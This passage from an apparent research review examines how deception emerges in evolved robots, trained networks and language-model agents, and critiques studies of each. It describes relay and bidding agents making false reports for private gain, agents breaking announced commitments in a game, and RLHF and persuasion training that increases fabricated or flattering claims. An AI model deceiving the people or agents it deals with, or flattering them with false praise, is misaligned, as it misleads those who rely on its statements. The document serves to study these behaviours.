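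The robots' lights became useful if colony members shared genes or if selection acted on whole colonies. Clones selected by colony settled on one of two opposite codes, much like the learners in Lewis's game. The food code scored higher (260 points versus 197), but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations, because the code would have failed if only the senders or only the receivers had changed.

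Unrelated robots competing as individuals lit up far from the food in all 20 populations, but in 17 of them, robots still drove towards blue light.

Unlike the selfish agents in the negotiation game, these robots had an honest code to exploit. Floreano and colleagues suggest that it began as a side effect of foraging. Early robots lit up at random, but once they could find the food and stay there, most of the blue light was near it. Following the light then helped robots find food, and lighting up elsewhere could draw competitors away. When the researchers forced robots to light up at random in a separate experiment, the robots did evolve to approach blue light.

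Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, found a similar origin in robots with a shared interest. Senders could vary the strength of a signal to show where food was, but receivers came to rely on when the sender returned to the nest and how long it stayed, which already depended on the distance to the food. So agents with conflicting interests can acquire a code if their ordinary behaviour reveals information.

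### Why the robots never hid everything

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the process generation by generation, using unrelated robots selected as individuals. They divided each robot's view into four quadrants, ranked these by how much blue light they contained, and recorded how often the food lay in each. Their measure of information was

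I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

H is the entropy of those four frequencies. The score is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant and 1 if the light always shows the food's direction.

When the researchers made the lights flash at random, the robots' attraction to blue light averaged 0.20 on a scale from −1 (always repelled) to 1 (always attracted). When the use of the light could evolve, the information score peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The score would be about the same if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the other three equally often. It then fell until about generation 46 and levelled off above zero. Attraction to the light averaged 0.06 from generation 36 onwards.

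Mitri and colleagues explain the information that remained in the lights by weakening selection. A robot gains by hiding the food only if others would follow its light. As the lights became less informative, robots responded to them less, so lighting up near the food did a robot less harm. Random mutations then restored the behaviour about as fast as selection removed it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

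The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but not conclusive. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of 20 populations. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as expected under this explanation. But the information score didn't fall, because the robots had become better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

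This last result shows how hard it is to hide information that behaviour gives away. Suppose six of ten robots are at the food and light up 12% of the time, while the other four light up 15% of the time. Each robot is less likely to light up at the food, but on average 0.72 lights are on there, compared with 0.6 in the rest of the arena. The rest of the arena is also about 40 times larger than the food area, so light is still a good guide to the food.

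A sender trained by policy gradient should stop short of full concealment for the same reason. If the receiver hardly responds to the sender's messages, they hardly affect the sender's reward, so training does little to remove whatever information they still carry.

### Were the lights deceptive?

A light far from the food exploits a response that helps robots when the light is near the food. By Birch's definition, a robot that lights up there to draw others away deceives them. But the 2009 experiment gives good evidence only that selection favoured hiding the food, and weaker evidence that it favoured false signals. At first, robots lit up half the time everywhere. Their use of the light then fell, most sharply near the food. This suggests that they mainly evolved to go dark at the food, and that the lights elsewhere were partly left over from the random start.

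The harm to receivers is also hard to interpret. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), unrelated robots found less food than robots that couldn't see blue light. The researchers attribute this to the information that the blind robots' lights gave away by accident. That explains why the blind robots' lights were more reliable, but not why those robots found more food, since they couldn't see the lights. Following unreliable lights probably wasted the sighted robots' time or led them into crowds.

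At equilibrium, a receiver does no worse than it would by ignoring the messages while everyone else's behavior stays the same. The colonies' losses could be consistent with this rule, because with limited space at the food, each robot might gain by following the lights even though the colony would do better without the lights. Attraction to the light was also still falling in the last 200 generations of the 2007 experiment, so those populations may not have reached equilibrium.

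In the 2010 experiment, Mitri and colleagues also varied the degree of conflict by evolving 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1. The reliability of the lights rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). Among robots that couldn't see the lights, relatedness had no significant effect on performance, so communication probably explains the difference. How often robots used the light was a poor guide to its reliability. Frequent signaling was associated with better performance among clones and worse performance among unrelated robots.

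### When learning follows the same equation as evolution

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes robot models using criteria that separate a match in behaviour from a match in mechanism. Likewise, evolved robots and trained agents could both send misleading messages through processes that have little in common.

There is an exact link between evolution and one simple learning rule, which Cross proposed and Börgers and Sarin analysed. An agent chooses action a with probability π(a) and earns a reward r between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of that action by α r (1 − π(a)), where α is the step size, and scales down the others so that the total stays 1. Other choices lower π(a) in the same way, so its average change per play is

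α π(a) [u(a) − ū]

Here u(a) is the average reward for a, and ū is the agent's average reward over all its actions. Apart from α, this is the replicator equation, with an action's probability in place of a strategy's share of the population.

In the two-state game, for example, the sender's interests conflict with the receiver's in one state. There, the receiver trusts the false message, so lying earns the sender 1 and honesty earns 0. If the sender lies 10% of the time and α is 0.05, a lie raises its probability of lying by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. It lies once in ten plays, so the average change per play is 0.0045. The replicator equation gives the same answer, 0.05 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.1).

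A single run still varies around this average. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states that the path of two Cross learners converges to the path given by the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero. Many small steps average out the noise, so a large population isn't necessary.

Deep networks usually learn by policy gradient, which follows a different equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the standard version multiplies each action's update by that action's probability an extra time. An action that the agent rarely takes therefore becomes more common very slowly, even if its reward is high. The table gives about how many plays an agent needs before it chooses the better of two actions half the time, if that action's reward is always 1 higher and the step size is 0.01.

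| Initial probability of the better action | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 660 |
| 1% | 460 | 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 51,000 |

A larger step size would speed up every row equally, so it wouldn't remove the difference between them.

This matters when a sender starts to lie. Suppose the receiver trusts a message 99.9% of the time and the sender still tries the false message 1% of the time. The sender would be lying half the time after about 5,400 plays, but the receiver would need about 51,000 plays to lose half its trust, even if every message were false. Under the replicator equation, the sender would need 460 plays and the receiver 690. A receiver can therefore keep learning and still be almost as easy to exploit as one that has stopped learning.

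Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a coin-matching game where the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They compared policy gradient with Hedge, a rule that follows the replicator equation when its steps are small. Hedge's shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted, while policy gradient's grew with the number of rounds. Adding a third, useless action made policy gradient's shortfall grow much faster. They fixed this with a small change to the policy gradient update, which also improved results in simplified poker games.

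Other changes bring training closer to evolution. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, yields the replicator equation, but ordinary gradient ascent doesn't. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised form of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, also yields it if the agent knows the exact value of each action, which real agents only estimate.

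Exploration can play the role of mutation in trained agents. Garrido-Merchán's equation for Q-learning is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes all actions towards equal probability. The robots kept mutating, so some always avoided the light, including nearly a third in the last ten generations of the 2009 experiment. A trained receiver loses this source of variation when it stops exploring.

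### Where the link fails

The replicator equation can fail as a guide to deep networks even if their learning rule resembles it.

With only one sender and one receiver, learning follows a single path, and noisy updates from large steps or small batches of experience can push it far from the average. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner never changes again once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. Noise could therefore stop a cycle that would continue under the equation.

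In evolved robots, mutation has to produce a lie before selection can favour it, whereas the selfish agent in the coverage task could learn to lie by following its teammates' gradients.

Sharing weights also differs from being related. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that relatedness can partly offset a conflict between individual and group interests. When a cloned robot lies to another clone, the loss falls on the same genome as the gain. Copies of one neural network lack this protection if each trains on its own reward, because the sender's update includes its own gain but not its partner's loss. The receiver's update adjusts only how it responds. Such copies could learn to mislead each other where clones would evolve to be honest, unless the designer adds their rewards together.

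In a class of models in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014), players learn at different speeds because the replicator equation is multiplied by a factor that differs between them. This doesn't move the equilibria, but it changes the path towards them and can determine which one the players reach.

**Frozen partners.** The equation can still describe a sender facing a frozen receiver, but its predictions for the pair assume that both sides adapt.

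The robots' evolution didn't follow the replicator equation exactly either, because selecting the best fifth of individuals ignores how much better they did than the rest. These processes share at most a tendency for behaviour to become more frequent when it earns more, which is enough to predict the direction of change but not its speed.

### The five predictions against the results

| Prediction | Experiments | Do they agree? | Strength of the test |
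|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More conflict means less information | Condorelli and Furlan's learners on a line; Noukhovitch and colleagues' game on a circle; Mitri and colleagues' five levels of relatedness | Yes, although the learners on the line shared less than they could have when the conflict was small | Strong on the line, where theory gives the possible codes in advance. Moderate for the robots and the circle, where the results match only the direction |
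| 2. With enough conflict, no information passes at equilibrium | Condorelli and Furlan; Noukhovitch and colleagues; Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators; Mitri and colleagues' competing robots | Mostly. The robots kept some information | Strong on the line. Weak in the negotiation, where selfish agents communicated under a different ending rule. The robots' bodies also gave the food away |
| 3. Some deception can last if enough messages stay honest | Floreano and colleagues; Orzan and colleagues' public goods game; Condorelli and Furlan's version with unequal state probabilities | Partly. Robots still followed unreliable lights, but in all three experiments receivers did worse than with no channel | Weak. None of these experiments compared the rate of misleading messages with the most that receivers should tolerate |
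| 4. Play may cycle while information still passes | The line game with a receiver that always knows the code; Noukhovitch and colleagues; both robot studies with unrelated individuals | Yes on the line, probably on the circle. The robots' information score levelled off instead | Strong on the line, where a theorem rules out settling, but only if the sender keeps exploring and the receiver is much faster |
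| 5. Receivers that adapt discount misleading messages | Blumenkamp and Prorok's re-adapted team; Mitri and colleagues; Orzan and colleagues | Yes for the team and the robots. No in the public goods game | Strong against a liar whose policy has stopped changing. Weaker when both sides adapt, which only the robots and the public goods players did |

The first prediction has the broadest support, because it holds for tabular learners, neural networks and evolved robots. The third has the least, because it allows lasting deception only while receivers benefit on balance, yet receivers lost in the experiments that came closest to lasting deception. The agents in those experiments may not have been at equilibrium, or the receivers, like the robots, may have harmed each other by all following the same messages.

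Some of the agreement comes from the design of the experiments. The selfish agent's success against frozen teammates doesn't test the fifth prediction, but the team's later recovery does. In the hidden-role game, red hid its role only when it earned a bonus for doing so. The design may also explain the only clear disagreement with the fifth prediction, since agents in the public goods game were trained with the listening term.

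Floreano and colleagues also built conflict into their experiment by letting only eight of ten robots feed at once. But they did not reward robots for lighting up or staying dark, and robots in the same arena evolved honest signals under the other three conditions. This makes the experiment one of the better tests of whether deception depends on incentives, although the robots' misleading lights are harder to interpret than the selfish agent's false maps.

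### What learning adds

The learning experiments also produced results that the evolutionary models don't predict. In the circle game with continuous messages, for example, the receiver exploited the sender. Evolutionary work on deception mostly concerns how senders exploit receivers. The robots come closest to the reverse, since their lights at first revealed the food to competitors.

Senders and receivers can also differ more in how fast they adapt when they are trained than when they evolve. In the robot experiments, they came from the same gene pool and evolved together for 500 generations. A designer of trained agents can stop one side from adapting, or make it adapt so fast that it always knows the other's code. Freezing the receivers helped the selfish agent exploit its team, while a fast receiver on the line led to cycles that benefited both sides.

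The robots, however, are better evidence of what happens when many competing agents keep adapting to each other. The learning experiments with selfish senders mostly used one pair, or one selfish agent in a cooperative team. A population of networks with separate rewards, some of which still do not rely on the messages, would be closer to the robots' situation. If the robots are a guide, the networks would hide most of their information but keep responding weakly to each other's messages.

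## Do language-model agents mislead each other when their goals conflict?

The robots and small networks had to develop a shared code before they could use it to deceive. Large language models already share a language because they are trained to predict human writing, which includes many examples of bluffing, exaggeration and lying. A language model can therefore mislead another agent the first time doing so would serve its goal. A false message alone doesn't show that any reward taught the model to lie.

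The conclusions we can draw depend on what the researchers changed. Some only describe a conflict in the prompt, the text that tells a model its role and goal. Others let an agent rewrite its own instructions after seeing how it did. A few train a model's weights on a reward that depends on someone else's choice. This last method is closest to how the small agents learned.

### Conflicts described in a prompt

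Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave three language-model agents a search task. In each round, a coordinator picks four grid cells, each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, and sends them with their values to a relay drone. The relay reports them to a second drone, which has no other information and chooses a cell. The relay then chooses from the remaining three. Both drones have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

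Over eight runs of four rounds each, the relay misreported 72 of 128 values (56%), and every run contained false reports. It most often misreported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In one round, the two best cells were worth 2 and 1. The relay reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2, so the second drone took the cell worth 1, leaving the better one for the relay. The team scored 3, as it would have with an honest relay, but the relay got two of those points instead of one.

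A report like this fits the definition of deception, but it also follows the relay's instructions, because the team lost nothing. The setup also explains part of the high rate. A relay that misreported only the two best cells in every round would falsify half of the values, giving a rate of 50%.

Huang and colleagues didn't test a relay that had only the team's score to maximise, so we can't tell how many false reports came from the private goal and how many were mistakes. In the same run, the relay once reported a −1 as a 1 while the second drone went for another cell, so that false report gained the relay nothing.

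Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, compared conditions in a simulation where twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, build industry and weapons, raid their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everybody loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore it. In most conditions, agents could also announce whom they would attack in the next turn, or that they would attack nobody. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else.

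By this count, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it gave permission. The 44% is hard to interpret because an agent that doesn't do what it announced may have changed its mind. It announces a target before it sees its neighbours' next position, and the target may have armed itself in the meantime. Most of the lies were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different neighbour, and a change of plan would produce both. The clearest betrayal, promising peace and then attacking, made up only 0.4% to 2% of about 18,700 announcements.

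The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of misrepresentation because the game stayed the same, but the prompt in that condition had allowed misrepresentation.

It isn't clear that the lies harmed anyone on balance. Allowing agents to lie raised their average survival rate from 26% to 40%, or from 32% to 47% when they could see a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. That record made betrayals rarer but barely changed the overall rate of lying. Averages over twenty agents can't show whether false threats hurt the agents that received them, but replaying single turns with a true announcement in place of the false one would show this.

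In a hidden-role game, a player has a reason to deceive even if nobody mentions lying. The red soldiers that Aitchison and colleagues trained from scratch didn't learn to hide their role without a bonus, but a language model has learned about alibis before its first game. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play a text version of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors kill crewmates while the crewmates try to identify the impostors and vote them out. They ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of eleven combinations of crewmates and impostors, and used another model, Gemini, to label what the players said in meetings.

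Of the statements that Gemini labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, which are vague but technically true. Another 2.2% were outright falsehoods, 0.7% left out relevant facts, and the rest were missing or unreadable. None of these counts predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents favoured low-risk ambiguity over lying.

The players may also simply have been vague. Equivocation was the most common label for both roles, even though crewmates had no role to hide. About 98% of all statements were directives, such as proposals to check a room, which can be vague without being evasive. The researchers interpret the greater equivocation in games with more ejections as a response to suspicion, but those games also had more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

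### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

None of these models could learn from the result of a lie. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) added a simple form of learning that doesn't change the model's weights. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile listing its true skills, price and delivery time. GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner based on what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o, which can see the profiles, counts the false claims. After a session, a bidding agent reads the result, analyzes why it won or lost, and rewrites its strategy once.

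The researchers used 50 contracts to test six models that ranked near the top in October 2025. The table gives the range across the six when the prompt didn't mention lying.

| Measure | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Turns that contain a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |

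The agents were already lying in almost every session before the rewrite, so it can't have created the behaviour. It made the lies somewhat denser, and the agents won more often.

Even that comparison is shaky. The "before" figures match those from a format in which each bidder makes one proposal. In that format, the two bidders together won at most 12% of the contracts, although the client was instructed to name a winner. Also, in one-turn sessions, the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but the reported figures differ widely. Part of the jump in wins may therefore come from how the researchers measured the starting point.

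Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a single rewrite by a single bidder can't show that. Testing it would require a population in which most agents deceive and a few use another strategy, to see whether the few do worse.

They also steered the rewrite, using three models and ten contracts in a setting that permitted lying. They advised some agents not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, and encouraged others to deceive. Gemini won every contract when advised to be honest. But with that advice, Gemini and Kimi still made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without advice, though they made them in fewer turns. The researchers take the higher number as a sign that honesty needs more elaborate rhetoric. By their own definition, however, the number counts false claims, so the experiment did not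 compare honest bids with dishonest ones.

This weakens their finding that deception transfers better to new tasks. On nine contracts the agents hadn't practised on, Gemini and Qwen won all nine after encouragement to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after the honest advice. Both results are far above the 11% to 22% won by agents that had not rewritten their strategy, but the 67% doesn't measure what an honest bidder could do.

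The study offers more convincing evidence that agents made false claims deliberately. Each agent had its true profile in its prompt. In their written reflections, Gemini agents without advice planned to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen agents in 60%. When asked to judge their own statements, agents without advice recognised every false one. After being encouraged to deceive, Gemini agents recognised 67% of their false statements and Qwen agents 70%. Two human experts who checked 50 sessions mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which turns were deceptive. No experiment with small networks offers this kind of evidence.

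The contracts gave the agents a strong incentive to mislead, though. In the published example, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements. The client is told to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet them, but it has no way to verify the promises. Like a frozen receiver, it also doesn't learn from broken ones.

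These agents improved more like the buyer that simulated its seller than like an agent learning by trial and error. A bidder that reflects on a lost contract can draw on what it has read about clients, so it doesn't have to stumble on a lie by chance and then be rewarded for it.

### Models trained on what an audience chooses

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion weights, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, voted for one. Training then made the winning message more probable, which is close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's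 comments on the messages.

GPT-4o then checked messages about new items against the source material. The table gives the share of messages with false claims and, in parentheses, how many percentage points the trained model's win rate against its untrained version was above 50%.

| Task and model | False claims before | After training on votes | After training on votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
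| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |

False claims became more common in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small. Each task had 1,024 test items. If each model wrote one message per item, Qwen's false sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Its false social media posts rose from 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's false social media posts fell from about 80 to 57, while its win rate on that task rose.

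The false claims also can't explain most of the success. Llama beat its untrained version by 5.9 points in sales after training on votes and comments, but GPT-4o found false claims in only 2.6% of its pitches. If every one of those pitches had won, instead of half of them, that would have added 1.3 points. The model must have become more persuasive mostly by other means, and the extra false claims look more like a by-product than the reason it won. (The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.)

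The gain appeared with people as well as simulated buyers. El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a much larger change. It compares small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Here the reward was for immediate user satisfaction. After training, the rate at which the models made explicitly positive claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown.

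Suppose a product is as likely to be good as bad, and the model always praises a good one. Before this training, a praised product would have a 1/(1 + 0.118), or 89%, chance of being good. After it, the chance would be only 60%. Buyers who had adapted would trust the praise less, but those who trusted it as much as before would be wrong about roughly four in ten praised products, up from one in ten.

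A false claim is not necessarily a lie, because a model may not know the truth, as when it praises a product it knows nothing about. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) draws this distinction for models trained to change people's beliefs. When the reward depended only on how far beliefs moved, and not on whether the persuasion was honest, misaligned behaviour increased substantially. The fabricated claims came from both deception and hallucination, in which a model makes up content without knowing that it is false.

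In the same study, telling the model which strategies to use, starting from a stronger model and adding honesty to the reward made the models both better aligned and more persuasive. This suggests that training had stopped at a strategy of lying that worked, although a more honest and more persuasive one existed.

### Do the results from small agents carry over?

One reason to expect results from simpler agents to carry over to language models is that a policy gradient has no term for truth, whether it trains a sender with two symbols or a model with eight billion weights. The reward for El and Zou's models depended on someone else's choice, as it did for the selfish agent that sent false maps to its teammates, and nobody told either of them to deceive.

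A language model that misleads others might be copying lies from the human text it was trained on, so its behavior can't show whether deception requires examples. The robots that lit up away from the food had no examples to copy, which shows that deception can emerge without them.

In the small experiments, receivers that had stopped learning suffered the clearest losses. These included the client in the bidding study, the simulated voters and the second drone. Any model deployed with fixed weights is in the same position. People can learn, but someone who buys from a seller once and can't check the claims until later is not much better protected.

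Critics can reply that a language model that inflates its experience in a bid may be imitating what it has read about bidders, rather than responding to reward. This objection is strong against the experiments that only use prompts, but weaker against the before-and-after comparisons, because each model had read the same text before and after the training.

A better version of the objection is that reward only selects among lies the model could already tell, whereas the small agents had to discover theirs. This difference would matter for preventing deception, because removing examples of it from the training text might help with a language model but would do nothing for a robot. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats imitation of training data and badly specified rewards as separate sources of deception. That seems right, but it is hard to learn about either one from a model that has both.

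In a private code, a sender that lies too often destroys the code, because nobody else uses it. One dishonest model can't make the English phrase "delivery in 14 days" meaningless, because millions of other speakers go on using it honestly. Signaling theory's prediction that conflict leaves messages uninformative therefore applies to how much a receiver trusts a particular speaker, not to the language. This may leave language-model receivers more vulnerable to deception than small agents, since a new liar benefits from the trust that others have earned.

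Another objection is that the small agents hold no beliefs about truth, so they aren't really lying. The definition in *AI Deception* doesn't require intention, but it does require the receiver's belief to differ from the signaler's. It's hard to say what would count as the belief of a network that sends one of two symbols, but the answer is fairly clear for a bidder whose prompt states its delivery time.

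The best reply to the critics is that a false claim harms the receiver whether or not the model knows it is false. A reward for changing people's minds reinforces any fabricated claim that works, and under the selection-based accounts of deception that Birch discusses, the only test would be whether the false belief earned the reward. But the critics are right that the difference between hallucinating and knowingly misleading affects the remedy. Better knowledge should reduce hallucination but would do little about a model that already knows the truth. Methods that compare what a model knows with what it tells others will also miss false claims when the model doesn't know the truth.

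The strongest objection is that the designs favoured the deceiver. The selfish agent learned from gradients passed through teammates that couldn't change. The bidders competed for contracts that neither could honestly fulfil, and the simulated voters saw only the messages. In each case the researchers removed most of what discourages lying, such as complaints, refunds, rivals who check the facts and buyers who don't come back.

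Defenders can answer that many real settings lack these things too, and that an experiment has to create an opportunity for deception to test whether agents will take it. That is a fair answer to the charge that the experiments are rigged, but the percentages still don't predict how often a deployed agent will lie. Whether an agent misreports 44% or 94% of the time depends on how many cells there are, how often plans change and whether an honest offer can win.

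### Which claims can the evidence carry?

The best-supported claim is that rewarding a model based on what someone else chooses can lead it to make more false statements, even without an instruction to lie. *Machine Bullshit* shows a large effect, and Qwen's social media posts show a smaller one when the model is told to be truthful. The experiments with robots and small networks make it unlikely that the effect is specific to language models.

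Language-model agents can mislead each other when their goals conflict, but they don't always do so. *AI Deception* claims that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when conditions trigger it. However, Llama won more votes on social media while making fewer false claims, and the persuasion study found a reward that improved both honesty and persuasion. Among the small agents, the selfish one sent no harmful messages when it had nothing to gain from its teammates' actions.

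It is also reasonable to say that current language models will misreport facts available to them when a prompt gives them a reason to. The bidding study supports this most directly, because its agents recognised their own claims as false. Showing that conflict caused the false reports would require a comparison without the conflict, which neither the drone experiment nor the bidding study reports.

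Much less evidence supports the claim that agents become more deceptive as they gain experience. That evidence comes from one rewrite by agents that were already lying, measured against a doubtful baseline.

These studies also can't support predictions about two language models that keep adapting to each other, because in each of the training experiments only the sender changed. The re-adapted team, the discounting robots and the cycles on the line suggest different possible outcomes if the audience learned too, including recovery, near-silence and a code that keeps changing.
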